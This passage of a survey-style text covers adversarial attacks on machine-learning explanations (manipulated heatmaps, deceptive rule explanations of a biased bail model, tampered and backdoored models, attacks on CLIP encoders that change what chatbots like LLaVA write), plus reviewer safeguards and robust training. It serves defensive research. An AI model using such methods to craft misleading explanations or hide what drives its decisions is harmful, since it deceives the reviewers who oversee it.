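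If the explanation fits neither the true class nor the predicted one, the reviewer will probably notice. An attacker might still want this, because a few absurd results could persuade a hospital to stop using a good system.

### A reason that fits two classes

Some explanations support the wrong class as well as the right one. Vadillo and colleagues made a network classify a photograph of a Great Pyrenees, a large white dog, as a kuvasz, a white wolf or a Labrador retriever while the heatmap stayed the same. These animals look so similar that the same region of the image can support any of these classes.

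Explanations that show similar training images can be manipulated in the same way. In one case, the network classified a Labrador as a Doberman, and the explanation showed three training images labelled "Doberman". The attack had steered the network towards images that also contained a dog resembling the Labrador, so they looked like a sensible match for the photograph.

A photograph can also contain two objects that are each a legitimate answer. One ImageNet picture labeled "curly-coated retriever" shows both the dog and a suit. The researchers changed the predicted class to "suit" and moved the heatmap onto the suit. Even an expert would find it hard to call this wrong.

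### How time and expertise change the attack

What an attacker needs to achieve depends on the reviewer's time and knowledge. Vadillo and colleagues distinguish these situations, among others:

| Reviewer's situation | What the manipulation needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No time to intervene | A wrong class; the explanation is irrelevant | Self-driving cars, mass content filtering |
| No expertise | Almost any change to the class or explanation | A loan applicant who doesn't know the criteria |
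| Some expertise, and a wish for the model's help | An explanation that fits visible patterns in the input, the predicted class, or both | A person who can find dark spots on a skin lesion but can't diagnose it |
| Expertise in part of the task | A class and explanation that agree with the part the person knows | A person who recognises a dog but not its breed |
| Full expertise | Ambiguity | A photograph with two objects, a sentence with two readings |

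A self-driving car can fit two of these situations. Its passenger has no time to read an explanation on the road, but an engineer may study one afterwards to find out why the car made a mistake. A manipulated explanation could then make the mistake look justified, or hide a fault that had not yet caused a mistake.

The last row of the table overstates how reliably experts notice errors. Vadillo and colleagues define an expert as someone who will recognise a wrong output, so an expert can be misled only through ambiguity. Working clinicians do not always meet that definition. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites a systematic review of clinical decision support (software that advises clinicians), which found that incorrect advice led people to make errors they would otherwise have avoided. The effect depended partly on how the software presented its advice and how much effort it took to check.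 A tired radiologist with many films to read may be closer to the third row than the fifth.

### The input, the model and the delivery channel

In the X-ray attacks, someone alters the film before the network receives it, and the network and the Grad-CAM program then work as designed. A robust model makes this harder, but a robust class prediction gives no protection when the attacker wants to keep the class and change only the explanation, as with the heatmap that lost its left half. Preventing that requires the explanation to be stable as well.

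Someone can also manipulate explanations by tampering with the model itself. Researchers have built models whose explanations hide the features they use, with almost no change in their predictions. Baniecki and Biecek also list models with backdoors, which behave normally until the input contains a particular pattern. Testing a model's robustness on ordinary inputs does not rule out either kind of tampering. A model can be robust to every small change to an X-ray and still have been built to produce misleading heatmaps. A reviewer who receives a finished model from someone else therefore needs to know who trained it and on what data.

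An explanation delivered by someone else can mislead a reviewer even if neither the model nor the input has been manipulated. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares an online service to a bouncer who turns people away from a club because of their skin colour but gives another reason, such as their shoes. Someone turned away can check that the reason applies to them and is consistent with being refused entry, but not whether everyone with such shoes is refused.

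Le Merrer and Trédan prove that no single explanation from a remote service can rule out this kind of lie. The provider only needs to cite one of the many innocent rules that would give the same answer for the person asking. A false reason does contradict some of the provider's other decisions. If a bank attributes one refusal to an income below $40,000 but lends the same amount to a customer on $35,000 with an otherwise identical application, its stated reason cannot be the whole truth. But when the researchers simulated a user looking for contradictions in a credit model's decisions, the chance of finding one was low in practical settings.

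Where manipulation is likely to occur depends on who would benefit from it. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. A company that builds skin-cancer software with doctors generally wants its explanations to help them, so the main worry is an outsider who tampers with the images. A bank that has refused a loan has different interests, because the applicant may use the explanation to contest the refusal. The bank controls the model and the delivery of the explanation, so making the model robust would not protect the applicant from manipulation by the bank.

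The bank may be able to mislead a reviewer without lying. Bordt and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations, which a program computes after the decision, are so ambiguous in realistic cases that a provider can choose among several defensible ones. The provider can pick the method or settings that produce the explanation least likely to be challenged. Their argument concerns explanations of single decisions based on tabular data, such as age and income, and they accept that the same methods are useful for debugging.

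### A test of trust in a biased bail model

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether misleading explanations persuade people. They studied bail decisions, which determine whether a defendant goes home or waits in jail until trial. They recruited 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, and asked which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should or shouldn't use. The students most strongly rejected race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider past jail time and past failures to appear in court.

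The researchers then used data on about 32,000 defendants to build a model that did the opposite. Its if-then rules included race and gender and left out the two facts the students wanted. It predicted with 83.3% accuracy whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. The researchers also wrote three simpler sets of rules as explanations of this model.

Each explanation had high fidelity, meaning that its rules nearly always gave the same answer as the model. High fidelity doesn't guarantee faithfulness, because rules can reproduce the model's answers without using the same facts. Lakkaraju and Bastani show this with two features, x1 and x2, that are always equal in the data. The model predicts 1 if x2 ≥ 0, and the explanation predicts 1 if x1 ≥ 0. They agree on every case in the data, so fidelity is 100%, yet the explanation uses the wrong feature. They disagree only on artificial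 cases, such as x1 = 1, x2 = −1. In the bail data, other facts about the defendants similarly served as proxies for race and gender.

In the main study, 41 of the students each saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, chosen at random. All read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. They then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

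| What the participant saw | Fidelity | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the two wanted facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with the two wanted facts, without race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

The model was the same in every group, and the explanations differed little in fidelity. Hiding race and gender raised the share of participants who trusted the model from about one in ten to seven in ten. In their written reasons, the students mainly cited whether race and gender appeared.

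The study split 41 people into four groups of about ten, so one changed answer would move a group's percentage by roughly ten points. The gap between 9.1% and 88% is much too large to depend on one or two people. But one or two answers could explain the gap between 70% and 88%, so the study offers little evidence that adding the wanted facts increased trust further. The participants were also students assessing a whole model at leisure, whereas a judge or radiologist usually has one case and little time. *When AI Persuades* (2026) uses a related design to study persuasively framed prose explanations.

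This manipulation worked only by choosing what to show, and left the input and the model unchanged. The study is therefore direct evidence about the delivery channel, but it does not establish how often people would accept a tampered heatmap.

### What a reviewer can do

The easiest safeguard to adopt is for reviewers to record their own judgement before seeing the model's output and explanation. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, which interrupts automatic acceptance. For the X-ray wrongly classified as normal, a radiologist who had already written "suspected Covid-19" would have to resolve the disagreement with the model, and the reassuring heatmap over both lungs could not have influenced that first reading.

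Experiments mostly support this practice for advice that is wrong by accident. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a review of the evidence, reports that in single decisions, forcing steps of this kind reduced automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, more reliably than explanations did. But it also describes a study of 373 people in which three forcing steps did not reduce bias in judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The steps were least effective for participants who do not enjoy effortful thinking. In such cases, reviewers may be too unsure of their first judgement to keep it when the software disagrees.

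Forcing steps also have drawbacks. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that in earlier experiments, stricter steps improved decisions but made the software less pleasant to use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that compulsory checks can take up scarce time, become a ritual or strengthen a reviewer's attachment to a mistaken first view. The last risk is serious for human error confirmation, because a doctor who has written down the wrong diagnosis and then sees the software agree has even less reason to look again.

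A related forcing step, which requires reviewers to consider why the AI's suggestion might be wrong, may help there. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, which *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* also describes, this step reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. Reviewers must answer the question even when they agree with the software, so it could catch errors that a recorded judgement would miss, although none of these studies tested it against a deliberate attack.

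The effort of checking also matters. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less work than doing the task alone. A radiologist can check a heatmap that marks one suspected nodule by looking straight at the spot, but checking a "normal" result with both lungs marked means reading the whole film. Reviewers should therefore be most careful with explanations for the absence of a finding.

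Comparing several explanation methods can expose an attack aimed at only one. Baniecki and Biecek describe an image altered to change its Guided Backpropagation heatmap. The average of three other methods' heatmaps for that image was harder to manipulate, but an attacker who knew about the average could target it instead. McCoppin and colleagues suggest comparing heatmaps with models of human visual attention, but they did not test the idea. This comparison could even make reviewers more likely to trust a manipulated heatmap, because the most dangerous X-ray heatmaps were designed to mark where a person would look.

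A reviewer who has the model and the original input can recompute the explanation instead of relying on a copy that could have been altered in delivery. A reviewer without access to the model does better to test decisions than explanations. Bordt and colleagues argue that checking an explanation can at best show that it is consistent with the decision, and that an examiner who can do more would learn more from the decisions themselves. Anti-discrimination groups already test bouncers this way, by sending people who differ only in the suspected feature. For the bail model, an examiner would change a defendant's race, keep everything else the same and see whether the prediction changed. This test detects direct use of race, but not reliance on a substitute such as a postcode.

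Letting people question a model more freely may have a similar effect. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave the six students who had not taken part in the main study an interactive tool that could show how the bail model treated different races and genders. Only one trusted the model. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion. The tool also described the model accurately, and a provider with something to hide might supply one that doesn't.

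None of this forces an unwilling provider to reveal how its model works. Bordt and colleagues conclude that a society that wants to leave the provider no discretion would have to require models whose workings people can read directly. In the bail study, about nine in ten of the students who read the model's actual rules refused to trust it, which gives that proposal some support.

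## Making the model robust and what it costs

A short list of rules can make bail decisions, but software that reads X-rays usually relies on a neural network. Engineers can make such a network more robust by changing how they train it. Ordinary training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the loss, a measure of its error on the training images. It doesn't constrain the network's output for inputs between those images, so the output there can vary widely.

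### Training on worst-case images

Adversarial training replaces training images with the worst versions that an attacker could make of them. Madry and colleagues proposed the usual form of it in 2018, which Woods and colleagues write as

min over θ of the average over (x, t) of [ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, t) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, x for a training image, t for its correct class, δ for a change to the image and L for the loss. The inner part finds the permitted change that raises the loss most, and the outer part adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed images. Training alternates between the two, so the attacks change as the network improves.

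Solving the inner part exactly is impractical for a large network, so engineers approximate it with projected gradient descent. In their reproduction of Madry's method, Woods and colleagues took seven steps per image, each covering a seventh of the permitted distance, an RMSE of 0.01. They also tried a variant that checks the classification before every step and reverses direction once the network misclassifies the image. The network then trains on images close to the point where it starts to make mistakes.

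The main argument for adversarial training is that it directly improves the network's worst performance near each training image. Madry and colleagues also argued that a network able to withstand projected gradient descent should withstand other attacks based on first derivatives. The main drawback is computing time. Training an ImageNet network took Woods and colleagues about a week without adversarial training and several weeks with it.

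### Penalising the gradient

The second method developed from the calculation of how tiny changes add up. By that calculation, halving the gradient forces an attacker to make changes twice as large. Woods and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the loss:

penalty = ψ/(KN) × sum of (∂y/∂x)² over K randomly drawn class scores y and all N inputs x

The factor ψ sets the strength of the penalty. Penalising all 1,000 ImageNet class scores would take 1,000 extra gradient calculations per training image. Penalising one score chosen at random takes only one extra calculation, and over many images this covers every class. On CIFAR-10, penalising up to eight randomly chosen scores at a time instead of one made almost no difference.

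This penalty takes less computation than adversarial training and flattens the scores in every direction, not only the one an attacker would choose. But it acts only at the training images. In a ReLU network, the gradient can be zero at an image and jump right beside it. Woods and colleagues reduced this problem by rounding off the corner of ReLU and by combining the penalty with adversarial training, which searches around each image for such jumps.

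### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues improved in 2019, adds a guarantee that changes to an image below a certain size cannot alter its classification. Engineers train a network on images with random noise. To classify a new image, the program makes many noisy copies, classifies each one and returns the most common class. If the network returns that class with probability p under noise of standard deviation σ, no change with an L2 norm below σ Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Certified heatmaps use the same formula.

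With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. This is an RMSE of about 0.010 when spread over the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 photograph, and 0.0015 over the 150,528 numbers of an ImageNet photograph.

The guarantee also covers attacks nobody has found yet, but it holds only with high confidence because the program estimates p from samples. Each prediction takes about 100 runs of the network. A reviewer also needs an explanation of the whole vote, since a heatmap for one noisy copy explains only one vote.

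### Protecting only the explanation

Some training methods aim to stabilise the explanation and train the classification as usual. Chen and colleagues introduced one such method, robust attribution regularisation, in 2019. The attacker tries to change the Integrated Gradients map instead of the class, and training penalises the change. Baniecki and Biecek describe a later refinement that penalises only changes in the gradient's direction. This suits heatmaps because they usually show relative importance, which stays the same when the whole gradient is doubled.

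Dombrowski and colleagues penalised high curvature during training:

total loss = ordinary loss + ζ × sum of ‖H‖² over the training images

H is the Hessian, the model's table of second derivatives, and ζ sets the strength of the penalty. Computing H in full takes one backward pass through the network per input number, or 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 photograph. The researchers instead multiplied the gradient by a random vector and differentiated the result, which takes two passes and estimates ‖H‖² correctly on average. They also used weight decay, which keeps the weights small, and replaced ReLU with softplus during training. The three measures worked best together, and the networks reached up to 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10. However, the main tests used random noise, which is much milder than a targeted attack.

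Wicker and colleagues built their certificates into training. The engineer specifies how far each input may vary, and training penalises wide bounds on the gradient. Among the methods they compared, only this one produced networks with certified explanations on all six datasets, which ranged from financial records to colour medical images. A strict setting can restrict the network too much. On a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, the strictest setting produced a linear classifier, which cannot fully separate the crescents.

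These methods suit a reviewer who is mainly worried about attacks that change the heatmap but not the predicted class. They do not necessarily protect the prediction itself. For example, the function f(x) = 100x has the same gradient everywhere, so its gradient explanation never changes, but raising x by 0.01 raises the output by 1. In practice, the two kinds of protection overlap. Baniecki and Biecek report that a method by Boopathy and colleagues made both explanations and predictions harder to attack.

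### The Accuracy-Robustness Area

A network can be very accurate on clean images and useless under attack, or mediocre at both. Woods and colleagues combined accuracy and robustness in a single number, the Accuracy-Robustness Area. They plotted a network's accuracy against the size of the attack, measured as RMSE. The curve starts at the clean accuracy and falls as the attack grows. A classifier that always gives the same answer scores 10% on ten equally common classes under any attack, so its plot is a flat line. The Accuracy-Robustness Area is the area between the network's curve and that line.

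To draw the curve, the researchers attacked 1,000 images that the network classified correctly and recorded the smallest change they found that made the network misclassify each one. For images the network had misclassified from the start, they recorded a change of zero. The accuracy at a given attack size is the share of images whose recorded change is larger than that size.

If the curve falls roughly in a straight line, the area is a triangle:

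area ≈ ½ × S × (A − N)

The area is about ½ × S × (A − N), where A is the network's clean accuracy, N is the naive classifier's accuracy and S is the attack size at which the network does no better than the naive classifier. An adversarially trained network from Madry's group had a clean accuracy of 90.9% on CIFAR-10 and lost its advantage at an RMSE of about 0.03. Its estimated area is ½ × 0.03 × (0.909 − 0.1) = 0.012, and the measured area was 0.0124. A network that Woods and colleagues trained with both adversarial training and the gradient penalty had a clean accuracy of only 68.4%, but kept some advantage up to an RMSE of about 0.07. Its estimated area is ½ × 0.07 × (0.684 − 0.1) = 0.020, and the measured area was 0.0197.

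The less accurate network becomes the better one once changes exceed an RMSE of about 0.013, or roughly three brightness levels out of 256, which people generally can't see in these photographs. Anyone who expects deliberate attacks therefore has a reason to prefer it. For a hospital that expects only smaller disturbances, the more accurate network is better at every size that matters, even though the area under its curve is smaller. The area gives equal weight to all attack sizes, so a reviewer should look at the curve as well.

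### What robustness cost in 2019

Woods and colleagues measured these results with small networks, a ResNet-44 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 for ImageNet:

| Data and training | Clean accuracy | Area |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.2% | 0.0013 |
| CIFAR-10, weak gradient penalty | 92.4% | 0.0039 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 87.4% | 0.0107 |
| CIFAR-10, both methods, milder setting | 79.0% | 0.0163 |
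| CIFAR-10, both methods, stronger setting | 68.4% | 0.0197 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 65.6% | 0.0004 |
| ImageNet, gradient penalty | 45.5% | 0.0041 |
| ImageNet, both methods | 42.2% | 0.0053 |

On CIFAR-10, the weak penalty tripled the area without reducing accuracy. Adversarial training increased the area about eightfold but lowered accuracy by five percentage points. The strongest combination nearly doubled the area again, but that network made four times as many mistakes on clean photographs as the ordinary one. A radiologist would need a good reason to accept such a loss of accuracy, since most films reach the software without being tampered with.

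Models that lost more accuracy were not always more robust. On ImageNet, a stronger gradient penalty cut accuracy from 45.5% to 23.7% and slightly reduced the area. On pictures of objects cut from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, adversarial training alone achieved an area of 0.0025 with 60.8% accuracy. The gradient penalty alone achieved 0.0029, but with only 45.2% accuracy. Answering "person" every time would have scored 31.4%.

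Cohen's published results for randomised smoothing correspond to smaller areas of 0.0065 on CIFAR-10 and 0.0022 on ImageNet. The comparison puts smoothing at a disadvantage because the smoothing figures are guaranteed minimums, while the areas in the table assume that the attack found the smallest harmful change.

### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now usually compare networks on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests them with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. It reports robust accuracy, the share of images a network still classifies correctly under attack. In the main CIFAR-10 test, the attacker may change every colour value by up to 8/255, or eight brightness levels.

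An ordinary network on the leaderboard has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of zero. Madry's 2018 network scores 87.14% and 44.04%. In April 2026 the best network scored 93.68% and 73.71%, so its clean accuracy was only about one point below the ordinary network's. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues presented it in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They trained a far larger network with 300 million additional synthetic images. Robustness can therefore be achieved with less loss of accuracy, but this takes more computing and data, which a team with 247 chest X-rays may not have.

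Larger networks and more data will probably not close the remaining gap. Bartoldson and colleagues modelled how robust accuracy depends on network size, the amount of data and synthetic image quality. They predict that robust accuracy will rise slowly and level off at about 90%, and they consider it impractical to get a large improvement through scale alone.

The one-point difference also understates the loss in accuracy, because the ordinary network on the leaderboard is smaller and not the best of its kind. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust networks with that of ordinary ones. The table gives the average difference in percentage points for three of the four tests. The third column includes only robust networks for which Bunzel found an ordinary network of exactly the same design.

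| Test and permitted change | Mean clean accuracy of robust networks | Against the same design | Against the best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.5% | −7.9 | −12.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 66.6% | −14.0 | −29.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 73.1% | −8.5 | −17.9 |

CIFAR-100 has 100 categories of small photographs instead of ten, and robust training lowers accuracy much more there. On ImageNet, the mean clean accuracy of newly published robust networks rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024. Comparing robust and ordinarily trained networks of the same design is the fairest way to measure the accuracy lost to robust training, but the accuracies for the ordinarily trained networks come from published papers and model collections that may have used different training recipes. The comparison includes no networks newer than 2024.

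Robust accuracy is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it. One network had 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have ranked it first, but an attack adapted to its design lowered the figure to 73.10%. A 2020 method called *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks*, which also works on the network's gradients, has a clean accuracy of 93.79% and a robust accuracy of 0.26%. Woods and colleagues tested their networks only with gradient-based attacks, so the areas they report may be too high.

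A single attack size also says little about smaller ones. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) describes a method that varies the attack size during training and mixes in clean images. One CIFAR-10 network trained this way had these accuracies:

| Permitted change | 0 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.19% | 88.98% | 82.62% | 69.40% | 48.27% |

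The ordinary network on RobustBench is also a WideResNet-28-10 and is only 0.6 points more accurate on clean images. The best robust network of that design on the leaderboard reaches 67.73% accuracy at 8/255, but it has a clean accuracy of 92.16% and was trained with 20 million synthetic images. A reviewer worried about small disturbances can learn more from the first few columns of such a table than from the last.

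### Robust image-text encoders

Many newer systems rely on an encoder such as CLIP, which converts images and captions into comparable lists of numbers. CLIP can classify a photograph without further training by finding the class name whose numbers are closest to the photograph's. Chatbots that accept images, such as LLaVA, use one of these encoders, so an attack on the encoder can change what the chatbot writes about a picture.

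Training on a huge collection of images and captions has not made CLIP robust. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) reports a mean accuracy across 14 datasets of 62.03% on clean images and 0.05% when an attacker can change each colour value by only one brightness level.

Engineers can adapt an existing encoder instead of training one from scratch. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) finds that earlier methods left clean accuracy at only 49% to 56%, while its own variants kept 64% to 67%. The best variant averaged 57.2% robust accuracy. Another, which needed no training, reached 48.4%, about the same as TeCoA, an established adversarial training method. When matching photographs to captions, the ordinary encoder ranked a correct caption first for 86.0% of the photographs. FARE, another established adversarial training method, reduced this to 78.3%, while the new method reduced it to 83.6%.

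Other work also reports gains in both clean accuracy and robustness. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) improves on FARE by an average of 2.5% in clean accuracy and 6.4% in robustness. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) uses captions as well as class labels in training. Compared with methods that use labels alone, it raises average robust accuracy by about 12% at a perturbation size of 2/255 and 6.5% at 4/255, with a smaller loss of clean accuracy. LLaVA was also more robust at describing pictures and answering questions about them when it used the resulting encoder.

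The trade-off for robustness is therefore shrinking for these encoders too, although they had almost no robustness to begin with. Many of the tests allow changes of only one to four brightness levels, so a robust accuracy of 57% here is not equivalent to 57% on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard.

### Using a model that is interpretable by design

In a 2019 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Cynthia Rudin argued that people should make high-stakes decisions using models they can read directly, rather than black boxes with added explanations. Her main objection was that an explanation computed after the decision cannot faithfully describe the black box. With a short list of rules or a simple points system, reviewers can read the model itself, so they don't need a separate explanation that might be wrong.

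A model can be readable without being robust. If a bank's rule refuses everyone with an income below $40,000, one dollar can change the decision. But a reviewer can see the threshold and tell which applicants are close to it, whereas they would have to search for the weak points of a neural network.

This advice is harder to follow for images, because a rule about single pixels would mean nothing to a radiologist. Researchers have built prototype-based networks for this purpose, such as ProtoPNet from 2019. These networks convert parts of an image into lists of numbers and compare them with prototypes, which are similar lists stored from training images. A final layer adds up the similarities with fixed weights to produce the class scores. If the image shows a bird, for example, the reviewer can see which of its parts resembled which parts of birds in the training images.

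The final sum is easy to read, but the numbers in it still come from an ordinary neural network, so small changes to the input can disturb the comparison. *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (2019) describes an attack meant to make a network's prototypes contradict its classification. One handwritten 3 was at a distance of 0.28 from a prototype of a 3 before the attack. Afterward it was closer to a prototype of a 2, at a distance of 0.58. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021), slight noise made ProtoPNet match its prototypes to arbitrary places in a photograph, such as a head prototype to a bird's stomach.

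In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) changed the model instead of the input. They replaced a network's bird prototypes with the closest matches from photographs of cars, and it still identified bird species with 85% accuracy. Evidently, a network can treat images as similar even when they look quite different to a person. But a reviewer who sees two small patches side by side may still find a resemblance, because people tend to look for confirmation.

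An explanation can change and still be accurate. In *Robust Text Classification* (2023), replacing "saint" with "street" made a text classifier give a wrong answer. Its most active prototypes also changed, from examples about people and organisations to examples about places, which correctly showed why it had made the mistake. The handwritten 3 is more worrying because its prototypes no longer matched the classification they were supposed to explain.

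These attacks do not refute Rudin's advice for loans or bail, where the reviewer already understands the inputs and a few rules may be enough. But a prototype-based image network still needs protection against small changes to its input. The researchers who attacked ProtoPNet tried adversarial training as a remedy. Others have proposed it for concept bottleneck models, which first predict named features, such as the colour of a wing, and then use them to predict the class. An interpretable image model therefore still needs robust training, despite its drawbacks. Robust training can also make an ordinary network's explanations easier to read, because attacks on a robustly trained network tend to produce changes that a person can recognise.

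## Explaining a decision by attacking a robust model

Woods and colleagues could reverse the ordinary chest X-ray network's output with an invisible change to the image. When they made the network more robust, the attack needed a larger change, and the altered pixels were more concentrated. They could also run the attack in the opposite direction to emphasise the nodule. An image made by attacking a robust model this way is called an adversarial explanation. Reviewers read it as a picture of the features the model responds to.

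### Static and shapes

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) coloured each pixel by the gradient of the model's error. The result looked like static for ordinary networks but followed the edges of objects for adversarially trained ones, even though they only rescaled the gradients and clipped extreme values. They then altered photographs using projected gradient descent, allowing much larger changes than in training. Ordinary networks yielded noisy copies of the originals, while robust networks yielded images with visible traits of another class, which could often pass for members of that class.

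They explained the difference with an artificial task. One input has the correct sign 95% of the time. Every other input is almost pure noise, shifted very slightly towards the correct class. Suppose there are 10,000 of these weak inputs, each with a shift of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 1. Each has the correct sign only 51% of the time. But their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is correct 99.9% of the time, and ordinary training favours it. An attacker who moves every weak input by 0.06 changes their shift to −0.03, and the classifier is then almost always wrong. A classifier that uses only the strong input is right 95% of the time, and an attacker has to move that input by at least 1 to change the answer.

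The ordinary classifier's gradient consists of 10,000 equal, tiny weights, while the robust classifier's gradient is concentrated on one input. If the inputs were pixels, the first gradient would look like a uniform haze and the second like a distinct spot.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, analysed a related case, in which a difference between two classes can be small but very consistent. Suppose one input averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a variance of 1, and a second input averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a variance of 0.01. The two inputs are equally good evidence of the class. The best ordinary classifier weights each input by its average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 10, so its gradient points mainly along the smaller difference, which is harder to see. Ilyas and colleagues proved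 that robust training acts as if the variances were larger, which has the most effect where they are small. In one setting of their formula, the weights become 0.38 and 0.09, so the gradient points mainly along the larger difference.

### Patterns that people cannot see

The main evidence about real photographs comes from an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. They chose a class for each photograph in a training set, changed the photograph slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and labelled it with that class. To a person, the photographs looked unchanged and the labels looked wrong. The researchers then trained a new network on this set and tested it on unmodified photographs with correct labels.

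| How the training labels were chosen | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| A random class for each photograph | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| The same wrong class for every member of a true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The third method is the strictest test. If every cat in the training set is labelled "dog", a network that learns only visible shapes will call real cats dogs and score close to zero. The network trained this way scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%. The invisible changes must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the labelled class.

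Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns non-robust features. Their definition uses two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and treats a feature as any function f of the image. A feature is useful if

average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

and robustly useful if it stays useful after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to each image:

average of [ smallest y · f(x + δ) over permitted δ ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

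A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy on unmodified images, so it favors robust and non-robust features equally.

If an ordinary model relies partly on patterns that people can't see, an explanation that includes those patterns will look like noise to a reviewer, and a readable explanation has to leave them out. Ilyas and colleagues argue that forcing an ordinary model's explanations to look clean hides features that matter to its predictions. In their view, explanations can be both readable and faithful only if engineers train the model differently.

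It may be slightly too strong to say that people can't see the patterns models use. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people picked the label they thought a computer would give to an adversarial image. They did well above chance on most of the images. Also, not every attack exploits a predictive pattern. Ilyas and colleagues cite adversarial examples built by Nakkiran from which a new network could not learn to classify real images.

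In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose a different source for the static. A network can represent more features than it has units by storing them as overlapping combinations, which is called superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. This interference is small on ordinary images, but an attacker can activate many unrelated features at once so that their small effects on one target add up. In toy networks that compressed 100 features into 20 units, more superposition generally made attacks more effective, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In a real ResNet-18, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activity into individual features. At the network's last stage, a clean image activated about 126 of these features and an attacked image about 351.

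Engstrom and colleagues found in 2019 that units in adversarially trained networks correspond to concepts people understand. Superposition could also explain this finding, since a unit can stand for a single thing when features overlap less.

A readable explanation of an ordinary image leaves out little that affected the decision if the static is mostly interference, but it leaves out part of the model's evidence if the static consists of predictive patterns. The mislabelling experiment is evidence for predictive patterns, since a network could not learn to recognise real dogs from meaningless interference. Gorton and Lewis reply that the interfering combinations come from circuits that are useful in themselves. They could not vary superposition directly in a real network, so nobody knows how much of the static superposition accounts for.

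### Which kind of robustness matters

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, measured how closely a gradient resembles the image it explains. They defined alignment as

alignment = |x · g| / ‖g‖

where x is the image, g is the gradient of the predicted class's score, and x · g multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results. For the simplest linear classifier with two classes, alignment equals robustness exactly. If the image is (3, 4) and the weights are (3, 4), the alignment is 5, and so is the distance to the nearest input with a different classification. If the weights are (1, 0), both are 3. The linear classifier that is hardest to attack at a given image is therefore the one whose weights look like that image.

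This rule holds only roughly for neural networks. The researchers fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with gradient penalties of different strengths, and the median alignment rose with the median robustness. In 16 networks trained on handwritten digits, it also rose but then levelled off. The researchers warn that alignment is an imperfect measure of readability. A map that copied the photograph would get the highest possible score, and Adebayo's randomisation tests had already shown that some convincing heatmaps traced outlines without depending on what the network had learned.

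Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, argue that the directions in which a model is robust matter more than how robust it is overall. Realistic images are a tiny fraction of all possible combinations of pixel values, and mathematicians picture them as a thin surface, called a manifold, within the much larger space of all possible images. A small change along the surface gives another realistic image, while a change that leaves the surface gives something that doesn't occur in real photographs.

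Suppose a model computes 2x₁ + 5x₂, and x₂ is zero in every real image. The gradient is (2, 5), which points mostly off the surface where real images lie. The 5 has no effect on real images, so a gradient penalty can shrink it to zero without reducing accuracy. Shrinking the 2 would make the model worse at its task. Moderate robust training should therefore remove the unrealistic part of the gradient first and leave the part that a person can recognise.

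To test this, the researchers trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with three kinds of robust training at many strengths. They estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and rebuilds them. As training became stronger, the networks became less sensitive to changes off the surface, while their sensitivity along it stayed about the same. Beyond a certain strength, they also became less sensitive along the surface, and accuracy fell steeply.

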